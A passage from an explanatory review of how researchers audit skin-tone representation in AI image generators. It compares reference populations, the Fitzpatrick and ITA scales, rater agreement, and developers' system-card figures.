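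One audit used a different scale from Fitzpatrick's, partly because the 2012 American National Election Studies had used it to record the skin tones of 1,994 people in a sample of the US public. In that survey, 60% of people were in the three lightest steps, compared with 96% for DALL-E 3 and 100% for Midjourney. Of the 195 images that showed any skin, only one showed skin darker than step 4.

The survey is an imperfect reference. It is from 2012, and O'Malley and colleagues warn that it may under-represent groups with low election turnout. Rating a person on a colour chart may also differ from rating a close-up of a generated rash. But using the survey avoids having to estimate skin tone from race, and these problems can't explain a gap as large as that between 60% and nearly 100%.

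The survey can also test the reference that Joerg and colleagues used. If "darker" means steps 4 to 10, the survey puts 39.7% of Americans in that group, close to the share that the team expected. But O'Malley and colleagues themselves describe steps 4 and 5 as "medium". Steps 6 to 10, which they describe as running from olive to black, hold only 20.8%. Matching the Massey-Martin steps to Fitzpatrick types is guesswork, but it shows how the verdict on one generator depends on the reference:

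| Reference | Expected darker share | Firefly's 38.1% would be |
|---|---|---|
| US census figures on race, as the chi-square result implies | About 37% to 39% | A match |
| US skin-tone survey, steps 4 to 10 | 39.7% | A close match |
| US skin-tone survey, steps 6 to 10 | 20.8% | Nearly twice the expected share |
| Equal shares of six types, with IV to VI as darker | 50% | Well below |
| Equal shares of six types, with V and VI as darker | 33.3% | Slightly above |

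The results for the other three generators depend less on this choice. Their shares of darker skin, 3.9% to 8.7%, are well below every expected share in the table. Only a very strict definition of dark skin would change that. People at steps 8 to 10, from brown to black, make up 7.8% of the survey sample, slightly less than Stable Diffusion's share.

O'Malley and colleagues also tried to correct the imbalance. They built a custom version of ChatGPT that drew a random number for each request, used it to look up a skin colour in a table based on the survey, and added that colour to the prompt for DALL-E 3. The resulting 100 images were much more varied, and the researchers concluded that the skin tones no longer differed significantly from the survey (P = 0.04).

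That conclusion depends on their strict threshold of 0.01. Under the more common threshold of 0.05, the difference would be significant. After the correction, 78% of the images still fell in the three lightest steps, compared with 60% of the survey sample, and 11% fell in steps 6 to 10, compared with 21%. The correction clearly helped, but the images still showed only about half as many darker-skinned people as expected from the survey.

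A survey of the general public may also be the wrong reference for pictures of patients. If a disease is more common in some groups than in others, an accurate set of pictures would match the skin tones of people with the disease rather than those of the public. For teaching, equal numbers of light, medium and dark examples could be more useful than a representative sample of any population, because students who have seen a rash on dark skin only once or twice may not recognise it.

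### Can race stand in for skin type?

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) allows a more direct test. A system card is a developer's published account of how it tested a model and what safeguards it added. OpenAI generated images of people from a set of prompts and used automated methods to classify them by both race and skin tone.

Among people generated one at a time, 67% were White but only 59% had light skin. Another 19% were Black, while 12% had dark skin and none had very dark skin. At least 7 of every 19 Black people, more than a third, must therefore have had medium or light skin. Some of the mismatch may come from classification errors, but an auditor who relied on similar tools would make similar errors.

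Suppose an auditor expected 19% of these people to have dark skin because 19% of the reference population was Black. The auditor would report a shortage of seven percentage points, even though the images contained exactly the expected share of Black people.

Nizam and Davis specified race in their prompts and measured the skin type of the resulting faces. In one set of 50 images of people in high-status jobs, 80% of the prompts asked for Black people, 10% for Indian people, and 5% each for White and Asian people. They measured 43 of the faces as type VI, seven as types I to III, and none as type IV or V. Since 40 prompts asked for Black people, at least three of the type VI faces came from prompts for people of other races.

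The absence of types IV and V is odd because the set included five prompts for Indian people. The generator may have drawn only stereotyped extremes of skin tone. The cutoffs could also explain the absence, if Nizam and Davis used the table that puts every ITA of 10 degrees or below into type VI. In either case, the racial mix of the prompts would have been a poor guide to the mix of skin types.

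Race figures are therefore a usable reference only for large differences. They can support Bloomberg's conclusion about fast-food workers, where the gap was 40 points. Joerg and colleagues concluded that Firefly matched a population, but race figures can't establish a match because the error in converting race to skin tone may be larger than the difference the test is meant to rule out.

### Occupations and a declared target

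Nizam and Davis treat the choice of reference as a value judgement that auditors should make openly. People can reasonably disagree about what mix of doctors a generator should produce, so Nizam and Davis let the user declare a target, and then they measure how closely the images match it.

The audit first used unmodified prompts to generate 50 headshots for each of 30 occupations with Realistic Vision 5.1, a version of Stable Diffusion that produces photorealistic images. It sorted the occupations into high, moderate and low status with the help of an international scale of occupational prestige. For high-status jobs such as judge and surgeon, type II made up 69% of the images, and types V and VI made up less than 2%. For low-status jobs such as janitor and farm worker, types V and VI made up more than 48%, and types I and II made up 24%.

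This contrast is strong evidence that the generator links skin tone with status, and it doesn't depend on an outside reference. The same generator and software produced both sets of figures, so a general tendency to measure faces as too light or too dark would affect both. Several of the low-status jobs, such as landscaper and construction worker, are outdoors, and the generator may have distorted the comparison by giving those people tans, shadows or warmer light. But these effects seem unlikely to explain a difference of more than 46 points.

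Showing that the generator exaggerates reality requires an outside reference. Real occupations also differ in their racial make-up, so comparing its images of janitors and judges doesn't show how much of the difference matches the workforce and how much exceeds it.

Prompts that didn't mention a job gave a similar pattern. More than 80% of the faces for emotional or abstract prompts such as "a smiling person" were type I or II, while "a person suspected of a crime" produced mostly types IV to VI. Nizam and Davis chose not to use arrest records as a reference for crime prompts because those records partly reflect how the police behave. Bloomberg's comparison with the prison population is open to the same objection.

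Next, Nizam and Davis used a language model, GPT-4o, to rewrite the prompts. For each occupation, the model looked up a racial breakdown and wrote a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor who is Asian". In the uniform setting, every group received an equal share of the images regardless of its share of the real workforce. The measured types changed considerably:

| Occupations | Skin types | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
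|---|---|---|---|
| High status | II | 69% | 27% |
| High status | V and VI | Under 2% | 30% |
| Moderate status | II | 33% | 24% |
| Moderate status | V and VI | 18% | 33% |
| Low status | VI | 34% | 18% |

A uniform target is easy to understand and requires no population data, but what counts as equal depends on the scale's categories. Equal shares of all six Fitzpatrick types would give two thirds of the images to the four types that Fitzpatrick devised for white patients, which isn't necessarily fair.

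For jobs, the uniform target also applied to race, not skin type. If the model returns four groups, such as White, Black, Asian and other, each gets a quarter of the images, but the faces may not divide evenly into light, medium and dark. Nizam and Davis set a target for skin type only when the language model couldn't find reliable population figures, as with "a smiling person". They then aimed for each Fitzpatrick type to make up about 16.7% of the images. For the crime prompts, every type ended up within two percentage points of that share.

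### Alignment error

Nizam and Davis reduce the distance between the images and the target to one number, the alignment error:

Alignment error = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)²

Here pᵢ is the share of images in category i, and qᵢ is the target share. The auditor subtracts one from the other, squares the difference, and adds up the results across categories. A score of 0 means a perfect match, and squaring makes one large gap count for more than several small ones that add up to the same size.

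The error score depends heavily on how many categories the auditor uses. Nizam and Davis usually combine the six types into three bins: light (I and II), medium (III and IV) and dark (V and VI). Suppose a third of the faces are type II, a third type III and a third type V. Each bin then holds a third of the faces, so the error against a uniform target is 0. With six categories, the target for each type is one sixth. Types II, III and V are each one sixth too high and the other three are each one sixth too low, so the error is 6 × (1/6)², or 0.167.

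The generator would thus score as perfectly balanced on three bins even though it never produced a face of type I, IV or VI, because a low score shows only that the broad groups are balanced. The absence of type VI would matter most to an auditor concerned about the darkest-skinned people.

The alignment error also doesn't show which skin tones are underrepresented. On three bins, a generator that draws two thirds light faces, one third medium and no dark ones scores 0.222, the same as one that draws two thirds dark faces, one third medium and no light ones. Auditors therefore have to report each group's share alongside the score.

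Nizam and Davis tested two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, that were supposed to make the output more diverse. Both gave worse scores than no correction, averaging 0.378 and 0.335 compared with 0.129. EntiGen did worse because it overshot, with types V and VI making up 77.9% of the people in high-status jobs and 92.9% of those in low-status jobs. Someone who checked only whether the share of darker faces had risen would have counted this as an improvement.

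Small samples also raise the score. If a generator produced faces in each bin a third of the time, the average score over repeated sets of N independent images would be (1 − 1/3)/N, or 0.013 for 50 images. Differences of around 0.01 between two small sets may therefore be due to chance alone.

On the original high-status prompts, the error was 0.313 for SDXL Turbo, 0.179 for Realistic Vision, 0.056 for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 0.037 for DALL-E 2. These large differences are a good reason not to apply one generator's results to the others. Rewriting the prompts reduced the average error for all four.

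Some of the exact scores are doubtful, however. If type II makes up 69% of the high-status images and types V and VI less than 2%, the error on three bins must be at least 0.227, but the published score for Realistic Vision is 0.179. Averaging the scores of separate occupations wouldn't explain the difference, because that average can't be lower than the score for the combined images. The percentage improvements listed for DALL-E 2 don't match its scores either. For high-status jobs, its score drops from 0.0371 to 0.0168, which is a 55% improvement, but Nizam and Davis report 80.3%. They also say they calculate the score only for targets defined by skin tone, yet they report it for jobs, where the targets were racial. The shift in the measured types is large enough to be convincing without these scores.

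### What developers report about their own generators

Developers can test their generators before release, on many more images than most outside auditors can afford. In its 2025 system card, OpenAI reported skin tone results for DALL-E 3 and for the image generator built into GPT-4o. It used four labels and cited the Monk Skin Tone scale, not Fitzpatrick's. The card doesn't explain how OpenAI reduced Monk's ten swatches to four labels.

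| Generator and prompts | Light | Medium | Dark | Very dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3, individuals | 90% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, individuals | 59% | 29% | 12% | 0% |
| DALL-E 3, groups | 88% | 9% | 3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o, groups | 62% | 24% | 15% | 0% |

The figures for DALL-E 3 are consistent with the outside audits. O'Malley and colleagues found hardly any dark skin in its pictures of psoriasis. The "ChatGPT-4o" images that Joerg and colleagues collected in mid-2024 probably came from DALL-E 3 too, because OpenAI didn't release GPT-4o's own image generator until March 2025. The newer generator produced a much wider range of people, but the share with very dark skin still rounded to zero.

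OpenAI put more weight on two other measures. One is the share of prompts that gave more than one skin tone in 20 attempts, which rose from 61% for DALL-E 3 to 96% for GPT-4o on prompts for individuals. This test is easy to pass. A generator that drew light-skinned people 85% of the time could score as well as GPT-4o, because its chance of drawing at least one person with darker skin in 20 images would be 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96%.

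The other measure is Shannon entropy, which OpenAI scales from 0, when everyone has the same skin tone, to 1, when all the tones are equally common. It rose from 0.18 to 0.50 for individuals. Entropy reflects how common each tone is, so it is more informative than checking for a single exception. Like the alignment error, though, it doesn't show whether the faces skew light or dark. A generator that gave everyone the same dark skin tone would score 0, and so would one that gave everyone the same light tone.

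OpenAI writes that there is no single "correct" balance of characteristics and that its choices may not match the population of any particular region, so it doesn't compare the shares with a reference distribution. But it treats a more even spread as less biased when it concludes that GPT-4o's generator shows less bias than DALL-E 3 on all its metrics. In practice, this makes equal shares the reference, although OpenAI says it doesn't expect perfectly uniform output.

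OpenAI's more recent reporting gives less detail on representation. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) has detailed results for violent, sexual, hateful and other prohibited images but no figures on skin tone, race or representation. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a newer card, for Images 2.6, and describes its contents as capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card* reports that specialised teams independent of the developers evaluated the generator for representation, but it doesn't name a scale or give any shares.

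Outside audits also lag behind the products. The four generators that Nizam and Davis tested date from 2022 and 2023. Balestri's more current audit, from February 2026, found that nearly 90% of the people OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 drew from neutral prompts were type I or II. That is a much lighter mix than OpenAI reported for GPT-4o a year earlier, but the prompts, the scale and the method of assigning skin tone all differed, so the two results can't show whether OpenAI's generators became more biased.

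## Do raters and algorithms agree on the type?

People who judge the Fitzpatrick type from the same picture usually agree to within one type, but they choose the same type only about half the time. Algorithms that compute the type from pixel colours agree with people less often. These results come from photographs of real skin, and only some of them apply to generated faces.

### Dermatologists, crowds and an algorithm

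*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) compared several ways of labelling the same 460 images of skin conditions, 320 from textbooks and 140 from online atlases. Three board-certified dermatologists labelled the images independently. Two companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, collected labels from crowds of annotators and combined them into one label per image. An algorithm converted the skin's individual typology angle (ITA) into a type. The table compares each method with the three dermatologists on the textbook images.

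| Compared with a dermatologist | Same type | Within one type | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another dermatologist | 50–55% | 92–94% | 0.84–0.86 |
| Scale AI crowd | 48–58% | 91–94% | 0.86–0.88 |
| Centaur Labs crowd | 38–43% | 79–88% | 0.83–0.88 |
| ITA algorithm | 27–40% | 69–76% | 0.52–0.57 |

Coming within one type is easy on a six-type scale. An annotator who rated every image type III would have been within one type of the dermatologists' ratings on 71% to 76% of these images, about as often as the algorithm.

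The correlation is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. A constant difference between the sets doesn't affect it, so if one rater always chose one type darker than the other rater did, their correlation would be 1 even though they never agreed.

Crowds from Scale AI and Centaur Labs also labelled the team's larger 2021 collection of clinical photographs, and 85% of their answers were within one type of each other. But Scale AI's crowd put 2,947 photographs (18%) in type I, while Centaur Labs' crowd put 5,561 (34%) there, so the share an auditor reported would depend on which company did the labelling. Combining types I and II narrows the gap to 47% against 53%, because most of the disagreement was over whether a photograph was type I or type II.

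Dermatologists also disagree about where one type ends and the next begins. One assigned type VI to 13 of the textbook images, and another assigned it to 30.

Exact agreement includes some lucky matches. Cohen's kappa is a statistic that allows for them:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matches, and pₑ is the share expected if both raters kept their overall mix of answers but assigned them to images at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The first two dermatologists chose the same type for 52% of the images that both could classify. The share expected by chance is 23%, so their kappa is 0.38.

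That figure counts a disagreement between types II and III the same as one between I and VI. Linear-weighted kappa gives partial credit when two ratings are close, and less the further apart they are. For the same two dermatologists, it is 0.64.

Adding annotators improves agreement with a dermatologist up to a point. When Groh and colleagues averaged three Scale AI labels per image, the correlation with the first dermatologist was 0.74. It rose to 0.84 with 12 labels and levelled off near 0.88. Audit results based on two or three annotators per face are therefore noisier than the crowd results in the table, which used hundreds of Scale AI labels per image.

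In the larger collection, the two crowds differed by more than one type on about 9% of the images. The dermatologists labelled 70 of these and also agreed less with one another, with correlations falling to between 0.59 and 0.66. The ITA algorithm's correlation with the dermatologists' labels was close to zero.

### Where the algorithm's errors fell

The ITA algorithm had an advantage in this test because Groh and colleagues chose its cutoffs to fit the dermatologists' labels, but it still made large errors. Of the 198 textbook images that the first dermatologist labeled type II or III, the algorithm put 41, about one in five, in type V or VI. The dermatologists rarely differed from each other by that much.

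These errors change the overall counts. Of the images this dermatologist classified, the dermatologist rated 57 as type V or VI and the algorithm rated 111, so an auditor using the algorithm would have reported nearly twice as many images of dark skin. The algorithm also assigned only 8 images to type IV, while the dermatologist assigned 47. The individual counts may be slightly off, because the published table of answers implies 35% exact agreement with this dermatologist, but the text of the paper gives 27%.

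Much of the error probably came from the algorithm's difficulty in separating skin from the rest of the picture. It identified skin by colour, and often discarded healthy skin or kept other things. In pictures of dark-skinned patients, for example, it often kept white underwear, which made the skin measure too light. Auditors who locate a face and mask out everything else should avoid some of these mistakes, so the algorithm's figures may be too pessimistic for portraits.

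Attia and Mukherjee (2026), in *CAMEO*, had similar trouble with close-up images of skin lesions. They tried to group 342 test images by ITA to compare a melanoma classifier's accuracy across skin tones. When they checked the "Dark" group, they found that many images were dark because of shadows, hair, pigment in the lesion or imaging artefacts. They abandoned the grouping and reported no accuracy figures by ITA.

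They give no error rate, but the failure is easy to understand because their images came from a collection with very few dark-skinned patients. If almost everyone in a collection has light skin, even a small share of light-skinned people measured as dark can outnumber the people who really have dark skin. An auditor faces the same problem with an image generator that mostly produces light-skinned people.

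### What annotators see besides skin

*Skin Deep* (Barrett et al., 2023) reviewed 50 computer-vision papers from 2017 to 2022 that labelled skin tone. Only nine described the labelling in detail, reported how many images fell into each category and analysed how uncertain the labels were. Of the other 41, ten did not describe the labelling process and eight did not name the scale. Readers of most of these papers had no way to judge how closely other annotators would have agreed with the labels.

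Barrett and colleagues then tested whether the design of the task affects the labels. They asked 165 people in the United States to rate six images each, chosen from 12 portraits and 11 close-ups of skin conditions. Participants rated each skin tone on a continuous slider with either Fitzpatrick or Monk swatches beneath it. They marked a lower and an upper limit instead of a single point, and the width of this range measured their uncertainty. Some sliders ran from light to dark and others from dark to light.

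Participants agreed with each other more about the portraits than about the close-ups. Neither the scale nor its direction significantly affected agreement. Participants generally marked narrower ranges, indicating less uncertainty, when the slider ran from dark to light, except for close-ups rated with Fitzpatrick swatches. Barrett et al. suggest that the less familiar order may have made people think harder. Another possible reason is that participants, most of whom were light-skinned, set the lower limit first and may have found it easier to place among dark tones that contrasted with their own.

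The result for portraits is good news for auditors of generated faces, who mostly work with portraits. But a face also gives clues to race and ethnicity, which annotators may use to guess skin tone. If they share a stereotype that people with certain features have dark skin, they will agree with each other and may all be wrong, which is a particular problem in a study of bias.

In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, Cu, Dundas and colleagues (2025) removed most of those clues by cropping photographs of 90 hospital patients to the forehead and cheeks. Three annotators rated every region three times. Each was consistent across rounds, and they largely agreed on which patients were darker. They agreed much less on the type itself, with a weighted kappa of 0.63 for one pair of annotators but only 0.39 and 0.29 for the other two.

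The main measure in that study was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates how much of the variation in a set of ratings comes from real differences between the people rated, rather than from chance or differences between raters. It runs from about 0, when the ratings carry almost no information about the people, to 1, when the raters agree perfectly.

The ICC for Fitzpatrick ratings was 0.66 for the average of all three annotators, which implies about 0.39 for a single annotator. With only three annotators, the 0.66 estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.87).

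Annotators can each be consistent but apply different standards, which is a risk for audits. If one person labels every face, their tendency to choose lighter or darker types affects the whole count, and checking whether they give the same answers twice won't reveal it.

Cu and colleagues also asked the patients to rate themselves, and the annotators tended to choose types nearer the middle of the scale than the patients did. This is weaker evidence of annotator bias than it seems. The patients rated themselves without a mirror, and an annotator who disagrees with a patient's choice of type I can only choose a higher type. Some shift towards the middle would therefore appear even if the annotators had no tendency to favour middle types.

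### Checking against an instrument

Researchers can check labels of real people against evidence other than another rater's opinion. For *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling*, Weir, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 64 patients, fairly evenly spread across the six types. A dermatologist determined each patient's type from a questionnaire about burning and tanning, close to Fitzpatrick's original method. The team also measured most patients' skin with a colorimeter, which records colour under its own controlled light, and photographed it through a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier for examining skin.

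Crowd raters who saw only the dermatoscope pictures matched the questionnaire type 55.8% of the time, with a weighted kappa of 0.66. They did best at the ends of the scale, matching 79.6% of type VI and 74.2% of type I, and worst on type IV, at 36.1%. Type IV lies next to the line that many audits draw between lighter and darker skin, so errors there can easily change an audit's result. Some of these mismatches aren't mistakes about colour, because two people with the same skin colour can burn differently.

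The colorimeter gave almost the same ITA in three readings, with an ICC of 0.98. The ITA computed from the pictures' pixels agreed poorly with the colorimeter's, with an ICC between 0.00 and 0.19 depending on how the dermatoscope lit the skin.

Benčević, Romić and colleagues (2026), in *Colorimeter-Supervised Skin Tone Estimation from Dermatoscopic Images*, trained neural networks on the same patients. One network learned to predict the colorimeter's reading from a picture. On patients left out of training, its ICC with the colorimeter was 0.94. A method that sorts pixels into clusters, as Balestri's audit does, reached 0.44, and one that averages patches of skin reached 0.58. The pictures evidently contain enough information to recover skin colour, but simple pixel averages don't recover it well.

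Auditors can't apply this network directly to generated faces. It learned how particular dermatoscopes and cameras, with their own lights, record skin colour, and an image generator has no fixed camera or light. They also couldn't retrain it the same way, because that would require colorimeter readings of the people pictured, and generated faces have no real skin to measure.

A second network predicted the Fitzpatrick type and did less well, with a weighted kappa of 0.53. Its average error was close to zero because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. In the table below, a positive number means the network chose too dark a type. The last column shows the errors after a standard colour correction that estimates the lighting from the whole image.

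| True type | Average error, in types | After colour correction |
|---|---|---|
| I | +1.21 | +1.28 |
| II | +0.47 | +0.56 |
| III | −0.57 | −0.40 |
| IV | −0.33 | −0.29 |
| V | −0.43 | −0.52 |
| VI | −0.83 | −0.99 |
| All | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The errors cancel out only because the study had similar numbers of pictures of each type. If half the pictures were type I and half type II, the same network would label them 0.84 of a type too dark on average. A labelling method that shows no overall bias on a balanced set could therefore still give an auditor badly biased results for a generator that produces mostly light-skinned people.

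Colour correction brought the overall average slightly closer to zero but made the errors larger for types I, II, V and VI. Weighted kappa also fell, from 0.53 to 0.51. Benčević and colleagues suggest that the correction treats some of the skin's own colour as the colour of the light, because skin fills so much of the picture. Balestri's correction avoids this problem by using only the background, but these results are still a reason to test any correction on each skin type separately.

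### Photographed people as virtual humans

Schneider and colleagues come closer to studying generated faces, because they measured computer-made images of people. They extracted the skin colour from 827 photographs in four ways, applied it to a virtual human in two ways and rendered each result under three kinds of lighting, which made 19,848 images. They then compared the ITA of each image with that of the original photograph.

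The median error rose steadily from 12 degrees for the lightest of the six ITA classes to 49 degrees for the darkest. Most of the dark-skinned people were assigned to a lighter class than their own. For the darkest class, the median error was 11 degrees when the virtual lighting imitated the photograph's but 54 degrees under a frontal studio light.

Part of this pattern comes from the ITA itself, which magnifies small changes in dark skin. Suppose brighter lighting raises the lightness (L*) of two faces by 5 units. The ITA rises by 6 degrees for a light-skinned face that goes from L* = 70 to 75, with b* = 15, but by 17 degrees for a dark-skinned face that goes from L* = 40 to 45, with b* = 12.

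These errors also don't measure how often an ITA algorithm misreads a face, because the rendering software may have made the skin lighter, and the algorithm would then be right to report a lighter colour. The reference values are uncertain too, because they came from the photographs, not an instrument. The team extracted each person's colour in four ways and used the ITA class that came up most often. For 18.6% of people, no class was clearly the most common, even though the photographs were standardised portraits taken under controlled lighting. Generated portraits vary much more in lighting, so different extraction methods would probably disagree about them more often.

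### Which errors average out

Random errors are as likely to make a rating too light as too dark, so over many images they cancel out in the average skin tone. If an annotator labels some type III faces as type II and an equal number as type IV, the average for those faces stays at III.

Audits usually report the share of faces in each group, however, and random errors don't necessarily cancel out in a share. Suppose that a generator draws 900 light faces and 100 dark ones, and that an annotator misclassifies 10% of each group. The annotator counts 90 light faces as dark and only 10 dark faces as light, and so reports 180 dark faces, half of them actually light, instead of 100. With ten times as many images, the reported share of dark faces would still be about 18%.

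An auditor who knows the error rates can correct for this:

True share = (reported share − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here f is the share of light faces counted as dark, and m is the share of dark faces counted as light. In the example, (0.18 − 0.10) / 0.80 gives the correct answer, 10%. But measuring f and m requires a set of faces whose true group is known.

Comparisons between generators are more reliable if the error rates are the same for both. Suppose 10% of dark faces are misclassified as light and 10% of light faces as dark. Generators that produce 10% and 30% dark faces would then appear to produce 18% and 34%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 16, but the generators are still ranked correctly.

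The error rates may well differ, because generators have different visual styles. Weir and colleagues found that lighting shifts human ratings as well as pixel measurements. On the ten-step Monk scale, raters working from photographs taken in ordinary white light chose tones 0.70 steps lighter on average than raters who saw the patients in person. With photographs taken through glare-reducing filters, they chose tones 0.15 steps darker.

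Suppose two generators both draw 10% dark faces, but one tends to produce dimly lit images, which raises the share of its light faces counted as dark from 10% to 25%. That generator would appear to draw 31.5% dark faces and the other 18%. The auditor would report a difference of 13.5 points where none exists, and generating more images would only make the auditor more confident in it.

The same thing can happen within one generator if it lights some subjects differently from others. Portraits of criminals may be more dimly lit than portraits of doctors, for example, so part of a measured difference in skin tone could be due to lighting.

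### No true type to check against

A generated person has no skin that could burn or be measured, so auditors can only compare one judgement of the picture with another, whether made by people or by software.

This isn't a serious problem if the auditor wants to know how viewers perceive the people in the images. The target is then the typical judgement of a large and varied group of viewers, so the studies of human agreement apply fairly directly. They suggest collecting about a dozen labels per face, choosing annotators who don't all share the same habits, and reporting how much they disagree.

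It matters more if the auditor wants to know the colour of the depicted skin apart from its lighting. The best available check is to run the same labelling method on photographs of real people whose skin has been measured, and to calculate its errors separately for each type. Virtual humans offer another check, because whoever renders them sets their skin colour and can change the lighting without changing that colour. A method that gives the same virtual person different types under different lighting will probably also confuse lighting with skin colour in generated portraits.

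A method that passed these tests could still fail on generated faces. Unlike a camera or rendering software, an image generator may light a face and its surroundings inconsistently, so an error rate measured on photographs or virtual humans is only an estimate of the error rate in the audit.

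## What does a six-category measure of skin miss?

Even if every rater agreed on every face, a Fitzpatrick count could still be a poor measure of skin tone. Critics object that the scale defines types by how skin reacts to sunlight, when auditors want to measure skin colour, and that six categories are too few. Giving each type an exact colour would address the first objection but still leave only six categories, while adding more types based on sunburn still wouldn't measure colour.

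### Sunburn is a weak guide to colour

In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* (2021), Howard, Sirotin and colleagues tested how well self-reported Fitzpatrick type predicts skin colour. At a US laboratory that tests face recognition, 345 people (181 Black and 164 White) chose the description of burning and tanning that best matched their skin. The team measured the lightness of each person's cheeks with a colorimeter.

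Fitzpatrick type explained 48% of the variation in skin lightness. Race explained 72% with only two categories, and adding type to race raised this only to 77%. Type predicted lightness mainly because Black participants most often chose type VI and White participants most often chose type III. The rank correlation between type and lightness (Kendall's tau) was 0.51 across all participants but 0.23 among participants of the same race.

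Some of that fall is expected, because skin colour varies less within each group than across both. Race would also probably predict lightness less well in a sample that included Asian and Hispanic people. Still, a correlation of 0.23 means two White people, or two Black people, can differ in type without differing much in colour.

Wilkes and colleagues found a similar mismatch in South Africa. They asked 556 adults at a research campus in Pretoria how their skin reacts when they first go out in the sun. Of the 390 Black participants, 43% said they only tanned, 35% burned and then tanned, and 17% burned without tanning. Another 4% said the question didn't apply to them. Since doctors usually reserve type VI for people whose skin the sun doesn't affect, Wilkes and colleagues concluded that most of the Black participants belonged in another type.

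The Fitzpatrick scale defines type I as skin that burns without tanning, and colour charts show it as the palest skin. Some participants may have understood "burning" differently from a dermatologist, but anyone who did burn without tanning would be type I by that definition, however dark their skin.

The team then compared Fitzpatrick types with the six classes of the individual typology angle (ITA) and found a correlation of 0.95. This doesn't contradict the answers about sunburn, because for this comparison they assigned the types from instrument readings of pigment. They chose the range of readings for each type themselves, since researchers had never agreed on the ranges.

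According to *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity*, only two out of three people put themselves in the same Fitzpatrick type when asked again a few months later.

Fitzpatrick type and skin colour are related. Lim, Olsen and colleagues (2025) asked 440 people for their Fitzpatrick type and for a description of their skin, from "very fair" to "very dark", and found that the mix of descriptions differed significantly between types. But in a sample that size, even a loose relationship can be statistically significant, so this result doesn't show that type is a good substitute for colour.

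### Doctors mix up type and race

Doctors who judge type by eye may be responding partly to a patient's race. *Racial Limitations of Fitzpatrick Skin Type* reports that race correlates with the types doctors assign, but not consistently with the types patients choose or with measured pigmentation. In its survey, just over half of respondents used type to describe race or ethnicity. The article suggests that misuse may be more common among doctors who don't have skin of colour, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.063).

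The same person can get very different types depending on whether a doctor asks about sunburn or goes by ancestry. Japanese women often call themselves type II but would be type V by ancestry. Yet *Clinical and Biological Characterization of Skin Pigmentation Diversity* reports that measured skin colours in Japan and China are "light" and "intermediate", the ITA classes that other researchers number II and III.

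Researchers who convert race into skin type must make the same choice for whole populations. *Stevens-Johnson Syndrome in a Patient of Color* compared pictures of a severe skin reaction in medical teaching resources with US census figures. It counted White and Asian Americans as types I to III, and Black, Native American and Hispanic Americans as types IV to VI, which put the expected share of darker skin at 33.4%. Moving Asian Americans, about 6% of the population, to the darker group would have raised that share to about 39%.

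### Does it matter if the face can't burn?

Howard and colleagues advise against using the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST) scale to evaluate computer vision. They argue that anyone who does use it should assign types only by interviewing people in person, because types judged from photographs "are not, in fact, FST". By that standard, nobody could use the scale to audit an image generator, because generated people can't be interviewed.

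An auditor could reasonably defend the count itself by treating "type II" as just the name of a step on a colour scale. If the step covers a definite range of colours, the count doesn't depend on whether real people with those colours burn.

But the defence works only if the auditor stops relying on the scale's medical meaning. A health survey that asked thousands of people about sunburn would be a poor reference distribution, for example, because many of the people it recorded as type IV would look like type II or V to someone judging their faces. The auditor also can't cite the scale's long use in dermatology as evidence that it measures colour well. Howard and colleagues point out that changing the questions or categories of such a scale creates a different scale, which researchers need to validate separately, and an auditor makes that kind of change by judging a picture instead of asking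 about sunburn.

### Six types of unequal width

If an auditor treats the types purely as colour classes and assigns them using the ITA, the usual cutoffs will divide lighter skin much more finely than darker skin. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters* also used these cutoffs. The table shows each class's width in degrees and the lightness values (L*) it covers when yellowness (b*) is 16. Real skin varies in yellowness too, but holding it constant isolates the effect of lightness.

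| Type | ITA range | Width in degrees | L* range at b* = 16 | Width in L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Above 55° | No upper limit | Above 72.9 | No upper limit |
| II | 41° to 55° | 14 | 63.9 to 72.9 | About 9 |
| III | 28° to 41° | 13 | 58.5 to 63.9 | About 5 |
| IV | 10° to 28° | 18 | 52.8 to 58.5 | About 6 |
| V | −30° to 10° | 40 | 40.8 to 52.8 | About 12 |
| VI | Below −30° | No lower limit | Below 40.8 | No lower limit |

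The widths in degrees exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a degree covers a larger change in lightness for very light skin than for skin near L* = 50. Type V is almost three times as wide as type II in degrees, but only about a third wider in lightness. It's still at least twice as wide as type III or type IV by either measure.

At b* = 16, a face with L* = 51.4 has an ITA of 5.0 degrees and one with L* = 42.5 has an ITA of −25.1 degrees, so both are type V. The 8.9-unit gap in L* is easy to see, and is about one and a half times the average colour difference that Amano and colleagues measured between people's inner and outer forearms. If a face with L* = 58.1 becomes lighter by the same amount, its ITA rises from 26.9 to 46.7 degrees and it moves from type IV to type II, skipping type III.

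A generator could therefore lighten most of its darker faces without changing its Fitzpatrick count. Suppose it generates 1,000 faces, including 150 of type V with L* = 42.5 and 50 of type VI. An update then raises the type V faces to L* = 51.4. Three quarters of the 200 darkest faces are now visibly lighter, but an auditor still counts 150 of type V and 50 of type VI. If the update had instead lightened 150 faces by the same amount, from L* = 58.1 to 67.0, the auditor would have counted 150 fewer type IV faces and 150 more type II faces.

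The position of the wide class depends on the cutoffs. Under the thresholds that Groh and colleagues fitted to human labels, the faces with L* = 51.4 and 42.5 are types IV and VI, so the count would show the change. Under the same team's adapted thresholds, both faces are type VI.

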